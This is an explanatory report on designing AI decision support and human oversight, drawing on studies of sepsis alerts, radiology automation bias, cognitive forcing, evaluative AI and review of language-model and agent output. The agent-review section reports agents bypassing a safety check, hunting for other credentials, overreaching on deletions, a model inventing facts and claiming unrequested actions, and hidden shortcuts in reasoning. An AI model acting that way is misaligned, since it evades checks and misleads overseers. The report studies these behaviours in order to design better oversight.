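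Adams, Henry and colleagues examined outcomes for patients monitored by TREWS in a 2022 study. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). Patients had better outcomes, including lower mortality, when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients were not assigned at random, although the 2026 commentary calls the study a trial. Every hospital had TREWS switched on, and the study compared patients whose doctors confirmed the alert promptly with those whose doctors did not.

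Those groups differed from the start. Doctors were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill overall, and such patients may do worse regardless of the software. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they could not measure a doctor's impression at the bedside.

Treatment times have the same problem. Patients with a promptly confirmed alert had antibiotics ordered about 1.85 hours sooner than the rest. But a doctor who has just recognised sepsis will both click "confirm" and order antibiotics, so the alert may not have caused either. Some of the researchers and the university also stood to earn money from a company that licensed the technology. The results are promising, but we cannot tell from them how many lives the alerts saved.

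### Newer results from hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the first version.

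That is a clear improvement, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. At Michigan, the model had no reliable score for 30 percent of sepsis patients before they fell ill, because a blood count was missing in the first hour. A screen without an alert could easily mislead staff about those patients.

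Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more likely to be useful. Silencing is also risky if a patient gets worse during those hours, so a marked change in the patient's condition should end it early.

Few studies have measured whether alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies, of which only three did so. One was a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, where alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. The median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

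*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes another randomised study, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. It combined a warning in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 out of 28, up from 22.5). The study tested the warning and the message together, so we can't tell how much the pharmacist contributed. But it suggests that designers should consider who receives an alert as well as how it looks.

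*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) reports that in another study of emergency care, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving an alert. The study compared death rates before and after the alert was introduced, so other changes during the same period could explain some of the drop.

### Alternatives to interruption

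A ranked worklist puts the highest-risk cases at the top, and people work down it when they have time. It suits predictions that are useful over days but poor over hours. With the second Epic model, staff would have to consider only four to eight alerts per sepsis case if they counted sepsis at any point in the stay, and Wong and colleagues suggest using the model to add patients to a watchlist. But a case can become urgent between checks of the list.

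A passive indicator, such as the TREWS icon, can also go unanswered. After three hours, 27 percent of TREWS alerts still had no verdict. A platform could start with an icon and interrupt someone only if the icon goes unanswered. At the TREWS response rates, waiting an hour before paging a doctor would avoid about half of the interruptions, but the other half would come an hour late. A shorter wait would make sense for patients who are getting worse.

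Grouping alerts by cause works best when one event triggers many of them. If GPS interference leads forty captains to switch off their AIS transponders, the coastguard officer needs one message about the interference, with a list of the ships, rather than forty separate alerts. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly wants alarms to lead operators directly to the cause of a fault. But a smuggler could switch off a transponder at the same time and go unnoticed in the list, so the platform should keep a separate alert for any ship with other evidence against it, such as a satellite image showing a second ship beside it.

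Interrupting makes sense when the operator's next check would come too late to act. The flagged ship could reach territorial waters as early as 03:05. If the patrol boat needs 35 minutes to intercept it there, it has to leave by 02:30. An officer who checks the worklist every half hour and last checked at 02:10 will not look again until 02:40. Unless the officer already has the record open, the platform should interrupt early enough for the boat to leave by 02:30, and the message should include that deadline and the conflict between the image and the radar. A ship that cannot arrive before 05:00 can stay on the list.

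## Should the AI's answer come before or after the person's own judgement?

An alert about the flagged ship can include the AI's answer as well as a deadline. An officer who reads "probable cargo transfer" before looking at the radar already has a conclusion in mind and may look only for evidence that supports it. The platform could instead ask for the officer's view before showing the AI's answer, or not show the AI's answer.

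| Order of work | What the officer sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | "Probable cargo transfer", then the evidence | The officer looks only for support |
| Own judgement first | The evidence and a question ("What is this ship doing?"), then the answer | It takes time, and the officer may cling to a wrong first view |
| Answer on request | The evidence and a button that reveals the answer | The officer presses it at once, or never |
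| Answer after a delay | The evidence, then the answer 30 seconds later | The officer just waits |
| No answer | Evidence for and against several explanations | The officer does worse than the AI would have done |

Most decision support systems show the answer first.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A 2023 experiment shows how strongly a wrong answer can influence specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

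| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch expected wrong suggestions to mislead beginners but was surprised that they affected this group too.

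*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these percentages directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and made many wrong suggestions (12 in 40). Experience may also protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 either way, though 30 readings are too few to show that false alarms don't affect them.

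An answer can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. In those cases, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they spent less time looking at the cancer. This is a good argument for showing the answer only after radiologists have searched the whole image, so that they have a chance to find what the AI missed.

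Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their experiment doesn't show whether a different order would have helped.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think about a case before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may use a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to explicitly rule out an alternative.

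*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. The workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some workers had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made workers click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

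These are the results for identifying the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, workers using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy also rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have added almost five points. This implies that when the AI was correct, workers' accuracy was about five points lower with the forcing designs, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

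The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a button, a delay or a first guess is best.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Although workers found the forcing designs more complex, the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The pattern was clearer across individual workers, as those who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less.

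Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of workers who got the whole task right (the ingredient and its best replacement) rose from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant gain. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient.

### Does judging first protect a correct answer?

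People who have already reached the right answer often give it up when the AI disagrees. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 participants 20 questions each about planning meals for people with diabetes. For each question, participants first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, after which they got one of six further aids.

Participants answered each question on their own before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases (46 percent). When the AI was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 64.6 to 67.5 percent, still below the AI's own 77.5 percent. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, and that order might have led even more people to follow its errors.

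Only 18 people tried each of the further aids, and the paper gives conflicting results for some of them. Accuracy improved among people who saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own confidence. It did not improve significantly when people had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, or when the AI asked them questions about its suggestion. Getting people to think more does not necessarily improve their answers if they have no new information to consider.

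People who judge a case first can also reconsider it superficially once they see the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An interface could ask people which finding changed their mind, since an overlooked shadow is a much better reason than the AI's disagreement.

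### Questions for the operator

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, propose a "reflection machine" that asks the decision-maker questions about the case and the recommendation. They combine categories from Socratic questioning, such as assumptions and consequences, with Liao and colleagues' bank of questions that users ask about an AI. The reflection machine would instead ask users, for example, whether the data are up to date or whether they have overlooked another possibility.

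The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment that presented explanations as either statements or questions. People either read that a symptom indicated a disease or were asked whether someone with that symptom necessarily had the disease. The questions made people better at judging whether the reasoning was logically valid. But AI-generated questions had disappointing results in the diabetes experiment, which suggests that a question alone may not be enough.

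Specific questions are likely to work better than general ones. If the interface asks "Are you sure?", the officer may just click "yes". It could instead ask "Could one ship have been at both positions at 01:05?", which the officer can answer from the record and which is relevant to the decision.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and in Miller's view cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

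Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works more like Prudence. In an example about skin cancer, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. It also shows that the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. An explanation of a recommendation usually leaves out such opposing evidence. The doctor can then check the other diagnoses in the same way.

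Miller also defends intuition. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. On this view, the software should help operators test their first idea rather than try to stop them from having one.

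One way to measure evidence for and against a hypothesis is the weight of evidence:

**weight = ln(P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | any other hypothesis))**

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of smuggling ships and 20 percent of other ships switch off AIS. Silence then has a weight of ln(3), or +1.10. If 30 percent of smuggling ships and 60 percent of others keep a steady speed, steady speed has a weight of ln(0.5), or −0.69. If the two facts are independent within each group, their combined weight is +0.41. If 30 percent of flagged ships are smuggling, this raises the probability that a silent, steady ship is smuggling to 39 percent.

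On a night of heavy GPS interference, perhaps 50 percent of innocent ships are silent too, which lowers the weight of silence to +0.18 and the probability to 20 percent. With the earlier threshold of 29 percent, the officer should send the boat on an ordinary night but keep it in port on this one. A display that still used the ordinary weight would mislead the officer.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluative AI with 302 online participants, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, a form of cognitive forcing that other researchers had proposed. The third group used evaluative AI, which showed evidence for and against all three prices but gave no answer.

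| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Participants took about the same time in all three groups. Those who saw evidence on every price also gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Hiding only the AI's answer worked badly, apparently because people could not tell which price the evidence supported and often ignored it.

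People who see all the evidence can still make the same mistakes as the AI. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and all the participants chose it, but the true price was high. Hiding the AI's answer helped little in this case because anyone could infer it from the evidence.

Results with doctors are less encouraging. Fischer and colleagues cite a study in which evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve doctors' accuracy but made them more confident in their decisions. That added confidence could make an error harder to correct later.

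### Pilots choosing an airport

People who see a recommendation tend to reason backwards, from the answer to the facts that would justify it. Forward reasoning support helps people work from the facts towards their own decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without revealing whether the model predicts one. The tool is meant to include too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in those parts can be fairly confident that the rest has none.

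Zhang and colleagues studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilots must choose another airport. They gave 32 professional pilots emergencies in a flight simulator, along with one of four versions of a planning tool:

- recommendations of up to three airports once the emergency began
- continuous hints about possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, which began in normal flight and adapted to the emergency
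- hints during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency
- neither hints nor recommendations

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other flights that would also go there. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. Nearly all the pilots, including those who saw recommendations, also considered airports they had thought of themselves. As experts doing a familiar job, they may have been less inclined than online workers to take the first answer.

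Hints helped pilots think about things the tool left out, and pilots who had both hints and recommendations decided faster. The measured times slightly overstate the benefit of the hints, because they exclude the attention pilots gave the hints before the emergency began. The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only about eight pilots per version.

Some pilots ignored the recommendations until they had made up their own minds, in effect imposing cognitive forcing on themselves. Others edited the tool's criteria until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the recommendation as confirmation.

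Similar hints could suit the coastguard. Throughout the watch, the chart could mark areas of GPS interference and ships that come unusually close to each other. When an alert arrived, the officer would already have some idea of what had been happening that night, like the plant operators who came in early to get a feel for the process.

### Reasoning cues for sepsis

Doctors often do more with AI information than accept or reject an answer. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided AI displays into separate pieces of information, or cues, and studied how doctors used each one. They followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four difficult sepsis patients, three with AI and one without. The cues came from what had happened to similar patients in a hospital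 database.

| Cue on the screen | What some doctors did with it |
|---|---|
| A possible treatment plan | Considered an option they had not thought of |
| Unusual features of the patient | Looked for more evidence to resolve a contradiction |
| Features typical of similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could observe |
| A moderate risk score | Tried a small treatment to see how the patient responded |
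| Different predicted outcomes for two plans | Chose the plan with the better prediction |
| Few other doctors had chosen a plan | Doubted their own preference for it |
| Most other doctors had chosen one plan | Chose it, or felt more confident if they already preferred it |
| A recommended plan | Accepted it, adapted it, or worked out why they disagreed |

A display that recommends nothing can still influence a decision, sometimes greatly, through the options it lists. In one case, a patient's breathing was getting worse, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered starting them and nine of those did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it.

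For another patient, the screen highlighted a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more signs, decided that her heart could cope, and went against the AI's data by giving her more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The cue helped doctors make a bolder decision against the AI, which a simple count of accepted recommendations would have recorded as a failure of the system.

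Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that such cues should focus on decisions where doctors' practice varies, such as how much fluid to give, rather than on steps that guidelines already settle. The cues should also adapt to the plans a doctor is considering and add solid evidence in complex cases. Some doctors wanted to see the unusual features only after forming their own impression.

The researchers did not measure whether the decisions got better. Cues about other doctors' choices need particular care, because a common treatment may not be the best one.

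### What the extra thinking costs

Asking for the operator's judgement first takes time. If the coastguard officer needed two minutes to form a view of each of the 31 flagged ships, this would take just over an hour. Even a 30-second delay on each would add more than 15 minutes, and the patrol boat may have to leave within 20. Asking first about only the five ships with conflicting evidence would take ten minutes. Miller likewise recommends evaluative AI only for important decisions that come up fairly rarely and leave time to explore the options.

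Annoyance matters because people can stop using a system they dislike. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer a recommendation because it is easier than weighing evidence themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also make people perform worse.

People may also learn to type the first thing that comes to mind, because any entry reveals the AI's answer. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took each worker about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether forcing still works after a hundred nights. The platform can check for this habit. If an officer enters "unclear" within two seconds for 90 ships out of 100, the question has become a formality and the coastguard should change or drop it.

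The most serious objection to asking people to judge first is that it can do harm when the AI is more accurate than they are. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the advice of a more accurate AI. Their own results show that the balance depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing people evidence on all three prices reduced their agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points but increased their disagreement with right ones by about seven.

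If those rates held for 1,000 decisions with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, replacing its recommendation with evidence would lose about 60 correct decisions and gain at most 21, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. At these rates, dropping the recommendation could improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. Dropping it could still be justified at a lower error rate if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the ones people would add.

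It makes sense to ask for the operator's judgement first when the operator knows something the AI does not, or when the record shows that the AI may be wrong. Both apply to the flagged ship, since the officer can radio its crew and the satellite image conflicts with the radar. For such ships, the alert could read "Silent since 23:40. Image and radar don't match. Decide by 02:30". The platform could hold back the label and percentage until the officer chooses a likely explanation.

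Even from this alert, the officer learns that the software has picked out the ship. If the platform mixed the random sample of five hidden ships into the ordinary worklist without marking them, the officer could no longer assume that every ship on the list was suspicious.

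## How should people review the work of language models and software agents?

"Probable cargo transfer" is one claim, which the officer can accept or reject as a whole. If the officer asks a language model for a briefing on the same ship, the answer might be: "The ship left port on Tuesday, went silent at 23:40 and met a second vessel at 01:05. Its owner paid a fine for smuggling in 2024. I have alerted the neighbouring station."

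Suppose port records confirm the departure and AIS data confirm the silence, but the claim about the meeting rests on the doubtful match, and the model invented the fine. The last sentence reports an action that the officer never requested and that may not have happened. All of these claims sound equally certain. Even if the model had hedged some of them, those might not have been the ones it got wrong.

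Spot checks offer little protection. If a briefing makes 20 claims and one is false, a reader who checks three at random will find the false one only 15 percent of the time. Otherwise, the reader sees three true claims and has more reason to trust the other 17.

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as databases, files and messages. A reviewer has to find out what the agent did as well as whether what it wrote is true.

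### Citations with the passage shown

When a briefing ends with a list of links, the reader has to open each document and search it to check the claims. The platform could instead attach a source to each claim and show the passage that is supposed to support it. Suppose checking a claim takes 40 seconds with a link and five seconds with the passage on the screen. Checking 20 claims would then take about 13 minutes with links and less than two with passages.

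Showing the passage also helps reviewers catch errors they could miss if they saw only a link. For example, the claim about the fine might cite a real inspection report in which officers searched the ship and found nothing. If the model has no source for a claim, the platform should mark it "no source". Reviewers can't tell from citations what a briefing leaves out, such as the ship's steady speed, so the platform could also list the main facts in the record that the briefing omits.

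In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three clickable links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

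| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in most of the earlier experiments. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

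The best combination depends on how often the model is right. If these rates held for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, people would answer correctly about 74 percent of the time with explanations and sources, and 69 percent with sources alone. People would do better with sources alone only if the model were right less than about 57 percent of the time. But an agency that is mainly worried about the model's errors might still leave out the explanation.

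People opened a source in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. The links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate even when the model's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. The experiment did not test showing people the passage itself, but the maze studies suggest that people would check more if they didn't have to search for the evidence.

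Citations from language models are often unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite an older evaluation of search engines built on language models, which found that their responses frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate sources. Those results are a poor guide to current models, and they may not apply to ship records because they come from web searches. The coastguard could measure the error rate in its own briefings by having someone compare 200 random claims with the passages they cite. Even if 190 of the passages supported their claims, a briefing with 20 claims would have a 64 percent chance of at least one bad citation (1 − 0.95^20), assuming independent errors.

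### Contradictions and repeated answers

A briefing can also contain signs that it is wrong. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and saw that they treated contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. In the main experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

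Software could look for such contradictions and highlight them. It could also ask the model the same question several times and mark the details that change. If five briefings name three different ports of departure, the model is probably guessing. Some users of the factory chatbot checked its answers this way by hand.

The lack of a mark would be weak evidence that an answer is right. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves, so a perfect detector of contradictions would have missed the other nine. Asking the model the same question repeatedly also misses any mistake that it makes every time. The mark should therefore describe the test ("same port in 5 of 5 answers") rather than use a word such as "verified".

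### Plans and requests for approval

One way to control an agent is to make it ask before it acts. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

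These rates alone don't show that users are careless with requests and careful with plans. Most commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the wording of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

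Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. But that would not easily explain why their performance declined during the session, a pattern that looks much like alert fatigue.

The earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile shows how much this matters. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes ten seconds to read. With a 17 percent chance of catching a dangerous command, asking is worthwhile only if such a command would cause more than about 16 hours of lost work (10 / (0.001 × 0.17) seconds). If the chance drops to 5 percent, the threshold rises to almost 56 hours. It makes sense to ask rarely and save requests for actions that could do serious damage.

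An officer can review an agent's plan with one decision, before any work begins. Suppose the officer tells an agent to clean up duplicate ship records, and the agent proposes to merge 40 pairs whose positions agree to within a mile. An experienced officer would see at once that ships in a crowded anchorage lie closer together than that, so the plan could merge records of different ships. If the agent instead sent 40 separate requests, such as "Merge record 2217 with 2240?", the officer would find the mistake much harder to notice.

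Approving a plan doesn't help if the agent interprets it too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only their own copies. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

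An automated check can make the same kind of mistake. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, Anthropic's check let 17 percent through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. The plan for the ship records should therefore list the 40 pairs and state its limits: "No other records will change, and no messages will go out." The platform can then stop any action outside those limits without inferring what the officer meant.

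### Previews and undo

A preview shows what an action would change before it happens. For the 40 merges, the officer could see the chart before and after, with the changed ships highlighted. The preview should put unusual cases at the top, such as three pairs that are almost certainly separate ships because both ships in each pair are transmitting AIS from different places.

An agent can work without asking about every step if people can undo its changes. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review the edits in the project's version history. The ship records would need a similar history.

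Undoing a merge restores only the data. If a patrol has already boarded the wrong ship because of the merge, the platform cannot reverse the boarding. Undo may therefore be useful only for a short time. The amount of control should depend on what happens if nobody notices a mistake.

| What the agent wants to do | Can the officer reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a ship's inspections | Nothing changes | An entry in the log |
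| Merge two records | Yes, if the platform keeps the originals | An entry in the log with an undo button |
| Merge 40 pairs of records | Yes, until someone acts on them | A plan and a preview |
| Alert the neighbouring station | No, although a correction can follow | Approval of the exact message |
| Send the patrol boat | Only by losing time | The agent may suggest it, but the officer gives the order |

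### Activity logs and displayed reasoning

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a night, so the officer needs a summary of its log. A language model will probably write that summary and may leave something out, so each part should link to the actions it describes. Software that doesn't depend on the model should also count the actions by type, such as "312 look-ups, 40 merges, 1 message sent". If the summary says only "Merged duplicate records and checked inspections", the officer can see from the count that it omits the message.

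Failed and blocked actions should appear near the top of what the reviewer sees. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials. A log of only successful actions would make the first agent's work look routine and might omit the second agent's search.

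Many systems also display reasoning, the text a model writes as it works out its answer. Reading it can help an officer notice, for example, that the model has confused two ships. But the reasoning is also output from the same model, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer. Training can make such omissions more common. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that in one Google training run that put pressure on a model's visible reasoning, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

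Reviewers have good reason to investigate when an agent's reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the agent didn't take one. The log of the agent's actions is a better record of what happened, provided that the platform writes each entry when the action runs and the agent can't edit the log.

Showing an agent's reasoning can also persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic's automated check therefore uses the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own comments. People might likewise benefit from seeing the action first, with the agent's reasons one click away.

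### Ninety-six seconds per item

All these tools take time to use, and agents can produce work faster than people can read it. A reviewer who has to approve 300 items in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, or 84 with an hour of breaks. If the agents double their output and nobody hires another reviewer, the time per item drops from 84 seconds to 42.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it takes effect. By April 2026, output per engineer had roughly doubled.

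The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each one doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Applying these percentages to every 100 earlier changes gives a rough idea of the effect:

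| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, even though reviewers together looked at more than twice as many changes as before. AI tools reviewed many of the changes that people did not, and the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

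It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a sign of mistakes, fell slightly. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also used AI under unusually favourable conditions. Its experience is even weaker evidence for the coastguard, because a patrol can't undo a boarding the way developers can often reverse a bad change.

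AI-written code may also take longer to review. At this company, it took about 20 percent longer than other code to get from the first human review to approval, although it did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds than human-written code. A manager who assumes that each review takes as long as it did before AI may therefore plan for too few reviewers.

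Open-source AI projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was lowest, at under 30 percent, for "fleet operators", the contributors with the most signs of automation. These results suggest that review is least common where a few people submit very large amounts of work.

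### Choosing what to review

Reviewers who can't read everything properly can skim it all or read part of it well. Suppose that 15 of the 300 items are wrong, and that a reviewer finds 20 percent of errors when skimming an item for 96 seconds and 80 percent when reviewing it for five minutes. In eight hours, the reviewer could skim all 300 items and find three errors, or review 96 items properly. If the reviewer picks those 96 at random, they find about four errors. If the platform can pick 96 that contain ten of the errors, the reviewer finds eight.

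Almost all of the gain comes from picking the right items to review. Items with missing sources, contradictions or irreversible actions are good candidates. Reviewers should also open a few random items from the 204 that nobody would otherwise read, since those still contain five errors.

People may not choose a subset to review without help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) reported on four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

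Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt the AI had only added to their work. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like ordinary grading that it brought back old habits.

After discussing the problem, the participants preferred to check selected answers. Some wanted to start with answers given zero or full marks and with unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to look for students the AI had narrowly failed. One participant who did this had a better experience than the rest of the group, because preventing an unfair fail felt worthwhile and taking marks away did not.

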